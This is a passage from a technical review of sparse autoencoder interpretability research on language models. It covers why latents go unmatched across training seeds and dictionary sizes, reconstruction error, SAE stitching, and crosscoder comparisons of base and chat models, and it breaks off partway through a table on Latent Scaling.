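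Nanda's initial guess was that a direction found by two seeds must reflect something true about the model. A commenter on the post suggested instead that the latents were dying. The L1 penalty pushes a useless latent to fire as little as possible, so for a given bias and length of encoder row, training looks for the direction $w$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)\right]$$

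The best direction depends on the distribution of activations, which is the same for every seed. Dying latents in different runs would then converge on the same direction even though it doesn't correspond to a feature. This would also explain why a new cluster formed around a different direction when Nanda forced the encoder directions to be perpendicular to the original cluster's direction.

Nanda found the argument persuasive, but two observations fit it poorly. The commenter expected dying latents to fire less and less often, whereas Nanda had seen the cluster drift towards higher frequencies late in training. If training were pushing these latents to stop firing, one might also expect their biases to be more negative than those of other latents, but the commenter found that they were not.

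If the commenter is right, a direction can recur across seeds because of the training method and the shape of the data, without corresponding to anything the network represents. But this case may be specific to one way of training SAEs. Nanda later found few ultra-rare latents in SAEs trained on a two-layer model, and TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty to push latents towards zero activation.

### Does each run draw from the same pool?

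A simple version of the rare-feature reading is that the network has more features than a dictionary can hold, all equally easy to learn, and each run learns a random subset of them. The features learned by two runs then overlap only partly, even though every latent captures a real feature.

Under this model, if there are $M$ features, all equally likely to be learned, and $m$ latents per dictionary, a feature learned in one run appears in another with probability $m/M$. Paulo and Belrose's 42% overlap with 32,768 latents would then mean about 78,000 features. Only about 420 latents would have no partner in any of the eight other seeds, but about 11,500 had none.

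The GPT-2 data contradict the model too. If every latent had the average reappearance probability of 0.75, chance variation over 95 comparisons would leave nearly all the estimates between about 0.62 and 0.88. Instead, 62% of latents had estimates below 0.05 or above 0.95.

The random-draw model can still fit the data if some features are harder to learn than others. Suppose each run learns an easy feature with one probability and a hard feature with a much lower one. Several such mixtures reproduce both of Paulo and Belrose's figures, 58% unmatched in one pairing and 35% unmatched in eight. The last column of the table gives the share each mixture predicts would remain unmatched after 95 comparisons.

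| Chance of learning a hard feature | Share of a dictionary they fill | Hard features in the network | Chance of learning an easy feature | Unmatched after 95 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 350,000 | 83% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 38% | 1.2 million | 67% | 15% |
| 0% | 35% | not applicable | 65% | 35% |

In the bottom row, the latents that never recur could be arbitrary directions that differ in every run, rather than real features. In the top row, every latent captures a real feature. Nine seeds are too few to distinguish these accounts, but about a hundred seeds of the same SAE could be enough. The 96 GPT-2 SAEs don't settle the question because they come from a different setting and the usual cutoff for unstable latents is too coarse. A feature that one run in a hundred learns would average about one match in 95 comparisons, so the cutoff would nearly always group it with arbitrary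 directions.

Real features probably vary in how likely they are to reappear, rather than falling into just two kinds. If the density of latents with a small reappearance probability $p$ is proportional to $p^{a-1}$, the share still unmatched after $k$ comparisons falls roughly as $k^{-a}$ when $k$ is large. A continuous range of reappearance probabilities can therefore produce the power-law decline that Paulo and Belrose observed. The constant offset in their fit would correspond to latents that never reappear, or that reappear too rarely to detect with nine seeds.

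Unequal chances also make the total estimated from an overlap too low. Ecologists have this problem when they use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping and some animals are harder to catch than others. The true number of features could likewise be far above 78,000. The top row of the table would require about 370,000 features in total, and the middle row well over a million.

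Features have unequal chances of being learned partly because they differ in how much they help reconstruction. A high-energy feature helps enough to justify a latent in any run. Many low-energy features may be almost equally useful, so small differences in the starting weights could decide which ones get a latent. This fits the lower frequency of unstable latents and the high transport cost of weak ones. However, a run can learn a feature too imprecisely to reach a cosine of 0.7, and under the matching rule that feature then counts as one the run failed to learn.

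### What do unmatched latents respond to?

Researchers usually use language models to check whether latents have intelligible triggers. One model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short explanation. A judge model then uses the explanation to predict which other texts activate the latent, and the detection score is the share of its predictions that are correct.

Paulo and Belrose scored all the latents of two Pythia SAEs in this way, with 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.72, and half the latents scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Latents found in more seeds scored higher on average, but a substantial fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored well. Paulo and Belrose had already reported this in the 2025 preprint, where they concluded that a single training run probably misses some interpretable features.

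Paulo and Belrose's examples include a latent for definite articles and other common words in legal language (score 0.91) and one for abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations (0.85). Their assigned partners both scored just below 0.5. Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs because one latent scored high and the other low, so the examples show that such latents exist but not how common they are. Like the latent for Supreme Court citations, both high-scoring latents come from legal text. The other SAE may well have had latents that divided legal text differently.

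Gerasimov and colleagues also found higher detection scores for stable latents, which got a perfect score about 4.5 times as often as unstable ones. Scores in the two studies aren't comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues tested each explanation on only 14 texts. By their description, they chose 12 of these as likely to activate the latent. If all 12 did and the other two did not, a judge that always answered yes would score 0.86.

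The explanations themselves differ more clearly. Gerasimov and colleagues counted how often certain words appeared in explanations with a score above 0.7.

| Word in the explanation | Reappearance below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
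| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Number of latents | 1,020 | 220 | 1,053 | 6,547 |

Explanations of unstable latents tend to describe spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Those of stable latents more often describe phrases, grammatical roles or meanings, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "so as to". After reading 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 new ones as stable or unstable.

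Most of the change happens at the very bottom of the range. Latents with a reappearance probability between 0.05 and 0.10 are much less likely than those below 0.05 to have an explanation about substrings, and five times as likely to have one that mentions a phrase. The paper gives no figures for the range from 0.10 to 0.90, where many of the unmatched latents in a single pairing lie, so we can't assume that those latents also respond mainly to spelling.

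A latent for words starting with "Tor" may represent a real feature rather than noise. GPT-2's tokenizer splits many names and unusual words into pieces, and the model has to keep track of the pieces to identify the word. There are too many such fragments for each to have its own latent in a dictionary of 16,384, so they are good candidates for the hard features in the pool.

Other explanations are less convincing. One unstable latent supposedly responds to names or parts of names beginning with "Alfred", "styl", "transc" or "University", and its explanation still scored above 0.7. A latent like this may combine several unrelated rare features, or it may have no coherent trigger. The explanations are also based mostly on each latent's strongest activations. An average unstable latent fires on about one token in 560, far more often than words starting with "Tor" occur in ordinary text, so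 some of these latents probably also fire weakly on tokens that their explanations don't cover.

### Removing unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the effect of unstable latents by setting their activations to zero. Stable latents fire more often, so to make the comparison fair, they zeroed $N$ randomly chosen stable latents in one condition and $4N$ randomly chosen unstable ones in the other, with ten random draws for each value of $N$. They measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reconstruction replaced the real activations.

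Removing $4N$ unstable latents made little difference to reconstruction and only a modest one to prediction. Removing $N$ stable latents did considerably more damage on both measures. The larger number of unstable latents more than compensated for their lower firing rate, because at average rates $4N$ of them fire about 1.6 times as often in total as $N$ stable ones.

The reconstruction result is closely related to activation energy. If $e$ is the reconstruction error before removal, removing latent $i$ changes the squared error on a token by

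$$\|e + f_i d_i\|^2 - \|e\|^2 = f_i^2 + 2 f_i \,(e \cdot d_i)$$

In a well-trained TopK SAE, the last term averages roughly zero, because otherwise making the latent fire slightly more or less strongly would reduce the loss. The average increase is then $\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]$, the latent's activation energy. So the reconstruction test mostly shows that unstable latents have little energy, less than a quarter of the average for stable latents if we ignore the cross terms between latents. Unstable latents fire about 41% as often as stable ones, so they must also be weaker when they fire, with a mean squared activation at most about 61% as large.

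The prediction test adds information beyond energy, because the later layers might respond strongly to a small component of the activation vector. On average, their response is apparently too weak for the unstable latents to affect predictions much.

Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from the pooled latents of several SAEs, including one from the least reproducible latents. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, this dictionary reconstructed activations less accurately than an SAE trained for just as long from random weights, so these latents were a poor starting point. But the comparison tests a whole dictionary of such latents, and a few of them might still be useful alongside stable ones.

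There is some evidence that less reproducible directions can help reconstruction. The dictionary made from the most reproducible latents initially contained none with a reappearance probability much below 0.3, but some latents moved to lower values during the brief training. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret the shift this way, but a latent that drifted at random would also become less reproducible. One could check by moving these latents back to their starting directions and seeing whether reconstruction gets worse.

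### Large effects on rare inputs

A latent with a small average effect may still be essential on the few tokens where it fires. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 3 nats, which cuts the probability of the correct next token to about a twentieth of what it was. The average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.00003 nats, which is easy to miss.

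The masking experiment averages over latents as well as tokens. GPT-2's SAEs have around 1,600 unstable latents each, and if a handful had large effects, a random sample would include only a few of those among many that do very little. The experiment is good evidence that unstable latents as a group matter less than stable ones, but it can't show that each of them is dispensable. Showing that would require removing them one at a time and measuring the change on the tokens where each fires.

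Even then, the evaluation text may be too short. A latent that fires on one token in a million has about a 14% chance of not firing at all in 2 million tokens, the amount of text Gerasimov and colleagues searched for examples to use in their explanations. Suvorikova and colleagues' synthetic test illustrates a similar problem. One document in 200 had a large influence on the result, but 145 of the 200 samples of 64 documents contained no such document. All 145 produced confidence intervals that missed the true values, and the intervals could not reveal the problem because a sample without the rare documents contains no evidence of them.

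### Latents from networks with random weights

An intelligible trigger is weaker evidence of a learned feature than it seems, because SAEs find explainable latents even in untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They made some copies by replacing all the trained weights with random ones of the same average size, and others by replacing all except the vectors that represent the input and output tokens. The remaining copies were the original models as they stood before training.

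For each SAE, Heap and colleagues generated explanations for 100 latents and used a judge model to tell correctly from incorrectly highlighted tokens. For the largest model, the scores of trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, and Anthropic had earlier found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. So the problem depends on the model and seems to get worse with size.

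A random network run on real text still assigns each token a consistent vector, and much of that information survives in later layers. If an input vector is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a sum of different directions with the same sparse coefficients $z$. An SAE can therefore find latents that fire on particular tokens, and these are easy to explain. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

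Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. Latents from random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs of trained networks have found learned features, not that these SAEs fail to find them.

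Reappearance separates the two cases much better, since most latents were unstable in the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. This may be because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and the SAEs had 16,384 latents. If most latents in a random network respond to single tokens, each run has to leave out most tokens, and different runs may leave out different ones. Neither study tests this explanation, and the most common tokens would probably get a latent in every run.

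Like those from random networks, many unstable latents in the trained GPT-2 respond to the form of a token instead of its meaning in context. If unstable latents mainly reflect information about the current token, they should become less common in later layers, where the network has combined that information with the surrounding text. With 16,384 latents, the unstable share in GPT-2 falls from 21.9% at layer 4 to 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10. Gemma 2 2B shows a similar decline, from 4.2% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. In Pythia-160M, however, the share falls from 13.6% to 6.2% between layers 4 and 7 and then stays about the same, so depth can't be the only factor.

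## Do unmatched latents capture what the other dictionary fails to reconstruct?

A dictionary's dark matter is what its reconstruction leaves out. An unmatched latent in $A$ is part of $A$'s reconstruction, so it is not in $A$'s dark matter, but its content may be in $B$'s. The accounting identity is consistent with this but does not imply it, so one has to look at $B$'s error on the tokens where $A$'s latent fires.

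### Adding a latent to the smaller dictionary

Leask and colleagues developed a test called SAE stitching. They take a latent from the larger dictionary $A$ and add its contribution to the reconstruction of the smaller dictionary $B$. The latent keeps its own encoder, so it fires on the same tokens and at the same strengths. They measure the change in mean squared error. They interpret a fall in error as a sign that $B$ was missing information, and a rise as a sign that $B$ already had the content and the combined SAE now includes it twice.

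Some algebra shows how much each outcome tells us. Ignoring a small adjustment to the bias, inserting a latent with direction $d$ and activation $f$ changes $B$'s error from $e_B$ to $e_B - f d$. The average change in squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(e_B \cdot d)] = \mathbb{E}[f^2]\,(1 - 2\beta), \qquad \beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f\,(e_B \cdot d)]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}$$

Here $\beta$ is roughly the share of the latent's contribution that lies in $B$'s error. The error falls when $\beta$ is above one half, meaning that $B$ misses more than half of what the latent contributes. A latent can therefore raise the error even if $B$ misses 40% of its contribution.

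The main experiment used GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. An earlier post on the same work, Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for inserting each of the 1,536 latents on its own.

| Highest cosine with a latent in the smaller dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (657 unmatched latents) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (879 matched latents) | 281 | 598 |

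About 96% of the unmatched latents lowered the error, so in this pair an unmatched latent nearly always carried something the smaller dictionary lacked. But about a third of the matched latents also lowered it, and looking only at unmatched latents would miss 31% of the latents that improve the smaller dictionary.

The latent for "make sure" is one of the 657. Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary respond to "suggest" and "note", to "surely" and "no doubt", and to words about protection and privacy. If the smaller dictionary lacks this content, its reconstruction should be especially poor where the latent fires.

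| Mean squared error | Latent inactive | Latent active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

On "make sure", the smaller SAE's error rises twice as much as the larger SAE's. The averages over all 657 latents show a similar pattern. However, the larger SAE also does worse on "make sure", even though it has a latent for the phrase, so about half of the smaller SAE's increase may come from these tokens being harder for both. The same averages for matched latents would also help, since a larger SAE might have an extra advantage wherever any of its latents fires.

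Adding all 657 unmatched latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents cut it by 18%, from 2.72 to 2.22, so the unmatched latents account for a little over half of the improvement. They also make the SAE less sparse. Bussmann and Leask report 53.1 active latents per token for a stitched SAE with 1,425 latents (768 plus 657), compared with 35.2 for the original. They acknowledge that training with a weaker sparsity penalty would also lower the error, so some of the gain may come from using more latents per token.

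To complete the transition to the larger dictionary, Leask and colleagues swap groups of matched latents. They link every pair with a cosine above the threshold, then replace the smaller dictionary's latents in each linked group with the larger dictionary's. Together, the swaps lower the error further and reduce the number of active latents.

When a feature is curved, matched latents can contain information that the other dictionary lacks, and inserting them one at a time doesn't reveal it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that occupy several dimensions, and illustrates them with SAEs that cover a circle using 4, 8 or 24 latents. If the latents are evenly spaced and only the nearest one fires, at the strength that minimizes error, four latents leave 18% of the squared length unexplained and 24 leave 0.6%. Each of the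 24 directions is within 45 degrees of one of the four, so all of them match at a threshold of 0.7. Inserting any one of them into the four-latent dictionary would raise the error, because the nearest of the four already covers at least half of its contribution. The improvement appears only when all 24 replace the four.

### What stitching says about the threshold

Leask and colleagues used the change in error to choose their threshold. For the GPT-2 pair, they chose 0.7, around the point where most latents switched from lowering the error to raising it, although Bussmann and Leask call the choice somewhat arbitrary. For two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the switch came at about 0.4.

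A Gemma Scope latent with a best cosine of 0.5 is unmatched under the usual 0.7 rule, but the smaller dictionary probably already reconstructs most of its content. No single cutoff can separate missing content from rearranged content in both models. The right cutoff also depends on the purpose, since Li's test of whether one latent can substitute for another pointed to a decoder threshold of 0.96.

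A simple model may explain the difference. Suppose $A$'s latent captures a feature exactly, and $B$ approximates it with one latent at cosine $c$, firing at the strength that minimizes the error. $B$ then reconstructs a share $c^2$ of the squared length, so $\beta = 1 - c^2$. The switch comes at $\beta = 1/2$, where $c = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, close to the value for GPT-2. If $B$ instead uses three perpendicular latents with equal cosines to the feature, they reconstruct half the squared length when each cosine is $\sqrt{1/6} \approx 0.41$, close to the value for Gemma. This explanation is plausible because a dictionary with 16,384 latents has more partial counterparts to combine than one with 768, but the two pairs also differ in model and SAE type.

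The SAE type matters because the GPT-2 dictionaries were trained with an L1 penalty, and shrinkage leaves part of every active latent's contribution in the error. Inserting a second copy of a latent could then lower the error by restoring what the penalty removed. In the one-latent model, let both dictionaries' latents fire at a fraction $1 - s$ of their proper strength. The switch then moves to

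$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2(1-s)}}$$

This is 0.78 for 10% shrinkage, 0.87 for 20% and 1 for a third. An exact copy would therefore lower the error only if both latents had lost more than a third of their strength. Shrinkage could explain some of the 281 matched latents that lowered the error, especially those that fire weakly, because the penalty removes proportionally more from them.

Shrinkage is a poor explanation for the unmatched latents. If the only error is that $B$ shrinks a single latent by 10%, adding a latent with a cosine of 0.3 to it lowers the error only if the added latent fires at less than 6% of the shrunken latent's proper strength. The least similar latents also tended to lower the error in Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU instead of an L1 penalty. Repeating the GPT-2 experiment with TopK dictionaries would be a cleaner check.

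### Latents trained on the error

One can also start from $B$'s error and check whether latents that capture it are unmatched. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) froze an SAE trained on general English web text and trained a second one, with 1,024 latents, on the first SAE's reconstruction error in a specialized domain. They then added the two reconstructions. The table shows the share of variance explained on text from each domain, for an SAE of Qwen 2.5 7B.

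| Domain | General SAE | With 1,024 added latents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian text | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |

The additions used five more active latents per token and changed the results on general text by less than 1%. The new latents also had low cosine similarity to the original ones, lower than the latents produced by the other adaptation methods Koriagin and colleagues examined. Content that a dictionary misses can therefore produce unmatched latents. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the same idea to a sequence of SAEs, each trained on the error left by the previous ones.

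An unmatched latent doesn't necessarily capture what the other dictionary fails to reconstruct. In one of their comparison methods, Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole SAE on the debates, picked the 1,024 latents whose directions had changed most, and inserted them into the original SAE. This raised the explained variance only from 0.693 to 0.703. Evidently, these latents either didn't hold most of the missing content or worked only alongside the rest of the fine-tuned dictionary.

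### Unmatched latents for content that both dictionaries reconstruct

Unmatched latents sometimes represent content that both dictionaries reconstruct almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied a direction that dominates the activations of many language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. A few activation entries take extremely large values on certain tokens, so the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, can account for up to 99.9% of the variance.

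A TopK SAE can reconstruct this component with one latent that points along it, or with several latents that each point partly along it and cancel in other directions. Both options can be exact, and TopK has no penalty on activation size that would favour the first. SAEs trained from different seeds therefore learn different sets of partly aligned latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. If two tiles from different seeds each have a fifth of their squared length along the principal component and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is only 0.2. Across ten models, at most 2.6% of tiles had a match in another seed, yet the error along the principal component made up less than 0.3% of total error.

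Tiles can look very important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one hurt the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside the principal component caused 88 to 100% of the damage. This suggests that removal does harm mainly by upsetting the cancellation between latents, so the rankings don't show that the other seed was missing something essential.

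Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised the matched share of GPT-2's top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the unexplained share of the variance outside the principal component fell only from 13.94% to 13.87%. Nearly all of the most important latents thus gained a match without the SAEs capturing noticeably more information. Most unmatched latents need another explanation, though, because tiles are only about 1% of active latents, and removing the principal component before training left the overall matched share between 44% and 68%.

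A dictionary can reconstruct much of the variance in synthetic data without learning the true directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of 3,200 true directions at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8. It still explained about two thirds of the variance, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). If the true directions were dictionary $A$ and the SAE were dictionary $B$, 3,197 of $A$'s latents would be unmatched at that threshold, even though $B$ would reconstruct most of their combined contribution.

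A dictionary can also miss content despite high explained variance. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the principal component unexplained. Two such dictionaries would both look nearly complete, yet each one's error could contain many of the other's unmatched latents. Training the SAE on activations without the principal component, and adding that component back afterwards, reduced this error by a third in Qwen but by at most 4.9% in the other models tested.

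Gerasimov and colleagues found that masking unstable latents did little damage to reconstruction. For two seeds of the same width, the content of one seed's unmatched latents would therefore probably explain only a small part of the other seed's error, even if the other seed missed all of it.

### Which part of the error could more latents recover?

In 2024, Engels and colleagues measured how much of the SAE reconstruction error a linear regression could predict from the activation vector. They tested SAEs of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the regressions on 150,000 activations and scoring them on another 97,000. The regressions explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, averaged over its entries, and 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. They call the predictable part of the vector linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.

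The linear part is not simply shrinkage. The predicted error had a cosine of about 0.5 with the activation vector, whereas shrinkage alone would give a cosine near 1.

Engels and colleagues propose a model in which the error has three sources:

$$e(x) = \sum_{i > m} w_i\, y_i \;+\; \text{Dense}(x) \;+\; \sum_{i \le m} \left( w_i\, y_i - \hat{w}_i\, \hat{y}_i \right)$$

Here $y_i$ is a feature's direction and $w_i$ its strength, and $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{w}_i$ are the SAE's versions of them. The first sum contains features the SAE has no latent for. $\text{Dense}(x)$ is anything a few directions can't represent, such as noise. The last sum is the error the SAE introduces by learning features imprecisely.

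More latents can recover the first sum. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, wider SAEs with the same number of active latents had less linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues infer that the absent features are in the linear error.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the fitted curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of variance is $0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$ for a dictionary of width $m$. At 16,384 latents this comes to 0.31. By this fit, unlimited width would remove 0.125 of that, or about 40% of the error. Linear error makes up about half of the total at this width, so roughly a tenth of the total would be linear error that extra latents don't remove. According to the survey, the constant is an extrapolation beyond the tested widths, and other methods might get below it.

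The two parts also differ less than their names suggest. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE for linear error explained 46% of the variance and the SAE for nonlinear error explained 41%. The latents for nonlinear error were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest and come from the error of a single SAE. In synthetic tests built from real SAE latents, the method estimated the dense and introduced errors well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added. It failed on sums of random vectors, where the supposedly constant part varied with the number of missing features even without noise.

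Later work fits the idea that the linearly predictable part of the error includes features an SAE could learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained on clinical text. The specialized SAEs left a smaller error on that text, and less of the error was linearly predictable.

Absent features are the clearest case in which an unmatched latent in $A$ carries information that $B$ lacks. Introduced error can arise even when both dictionaries learn a feature. If they tilt its direction differently, the latents may fail to match, and each dictionary may leave some of the feature in its error. A more accurate encoder doesn't seem to remove much of this error. When Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and optimized the activations for each token, the total unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed.

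### Error that both dictionaries share

No matching rule can detect content that neither dictionary reconstructs. Suppose $e_A = s + r_A$ and $e_B = s + r_B$, where $s$ is the shared error. The accounting identity contains only the difference $e_B - e_A = r_B - r_A$, so $s$ cancels. No latent in either dictionary represents $s$, so two dictionaries could match perfectly and still miss the same features.

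Engels and colleagues found that the tokens that smaller SAEs of Gemma 2 9B reconstruct badly are mostly the same ones that larger SAEs reconstruct badly. This suggests a large shared error, but it concerns only the error's length, and two errors of equal length can point in different directions. The two reconstructions provide a more direct measure:

$$\|\hat{x}_A - \hat{x}_B\|^2 = \|e_A\|^2 + \|e_B\|^2 - 2\, e_A \cdot e_B$$

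Suppose each SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, and the mean squared difference between their reconstructions is 10% of the variance. The average of $e_A \cdot e_B$ is then 15% of the variance, so the two errors have an overall cosine of 0.75. Each dictionary misses most of what the other misses, and only the remainder can show up in a comparison of latents.

Some of the shared error may consist of features that an SAE could easily learn. Two seeds of the general Qwen SAE would probably both lack most of the Russian features that 1,024 extra latents recovered, so neither would have unmatched latents for them. Rare features may also contribute to the shared error, because different seeds trained on the same text would tend to miss the same ones, at least as separate latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, when features occurred with very different frequencies, three of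 the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9% of them, almost all among the most frequent, while TopK recovered 43%.

Some features may be missing from both the latents and the error. In an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), two features that interfere with each other have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE recovers them as 0.2 and 0. This happens if the features point in exactly opposite directions, because the activation vector then contains only their difference. An SAE can reconstruct that vector perfectly without activating a latent for the second feature. Stitching would find nothing to add, and a second dictionary trained on the same activations would miss the same feature.

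## When two models are compared, does an unmatched latent show a difference between them?

Researchers also compare dictionaries from two different networks, often a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat model made from it by fine-tuning (further training, here on conversations). An unmatched latent could then represent something that fine-tuning added, such as a mechanism for refusing harmful requests, but it could also be unmatched for the same reasons as a latent in one of two dictionaries of a single network, and some of those reasons are common.

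### The crosscoder

The crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues designed reads the activation vectors of both models on the same token and computes a single set of latent activations $f_j$. Each latent then contributes to both reconstructions, with a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

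Nobody has to pair latents afterwards, because each one already has a direction in both models. The lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the latent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, summarize them in one number:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

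This relative decoder norm is 1 if the base direction has zero length, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They call latents between 0.4 and 0.6 shared, and those at 0.1 or below base-only.

Chat-only latents are analogous to unmatched latents, and researchers first interpreted them as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. Lindsey and colleagues described their model comparisons as very preliminary and said the method produced many latents they didn't understand.

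### Two ways to mislabel a shared concept

Unlike an ordinary SAE, a crosscoder has to let the lengths of its decoder directions vary. The original version adds up the two lengths in its L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

Minder and colleagues found that this penalty can make a latent look chat-only even though the base model has the concept too.

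They call the first problem complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept always appears at strength $S$ in one model's activations. If the concept's latent contributes $c$ to that model's reconstruction, the loss from this concept is $(S - c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is lowest at $c = S - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $S$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a concept of strength 10 in the chat model and 1 in the base model gets contributions of 9 and 0. The latent's base direction shrinks to zero, and the base model's share of the concept is left in the base reconstruction error.

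In the second problem, latent decoupling, other latents represent the concept in the base model. If a concept is equally strong in both models, one shared latent with two directions of length 1, firing at strength $\alpha$, adds $2\lambda\alpha$ to the loss. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each firing at $\alpha$, would add the same penalty, $\lambda\alpha + \lambda\alpha$, and give the same reconstructions, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

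Joining the two directions into one vector and penalizing its length would remove this tie. The penalty would then be $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda\alpha$ for the shared latent, less than the $2\lambda\alpha$ for the pair. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a crosscoder with that penalty doesn't produce exclusive latents at all. Penalizing the sum of the two lengths lets the method find model-specific latents, but it also allows shared concepts to appear model-specific.

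BatchTopK partly avoids both problems. It has no penalty on length, so nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, which favors a shared latent over a decoupled pair because the pair uses two places instead of one.

### Latent Scaling

To find mislabelled latents, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a chat-only latent's contribution is present in the base model. Their method, Latent Scaling, finds the multiple of the contribution that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$, one for each token:

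$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\left(y_i \cdot d_j^{\text{chat}}\right)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

If the target is another dictionary's error and the direction has length one, this is the same $\beta$ that determines whether stitching a latent into that dictionary lowers its error.

Minder and colleagues fit $\beta$ to each model's reconstruction and to each model's error. They compute the error without latent $j$, so that whatever the latent explains counts as error. Dividing the base value by the chat value gives a reconstruction ratio and an error ratio:

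$$\nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}$$

A high error ratio suggests complete shrinkage, and a high reconstruction ratio suggests decoupling. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2.

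Suppose a latent with a direction of length one fires at strength 10 on ten tokens. Suppose also that the chat reconstruction is exact and no other chat latent contributes along this direction, so both chat values of $\beta$ are 1. The ratios then depend only on the base model.

| Base activations along the latent's direction | Where the content goes | Reconstruction ratio | Error ratio | Result |
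|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on every token | Nowhere | 0 | 0 | Chat-specific |
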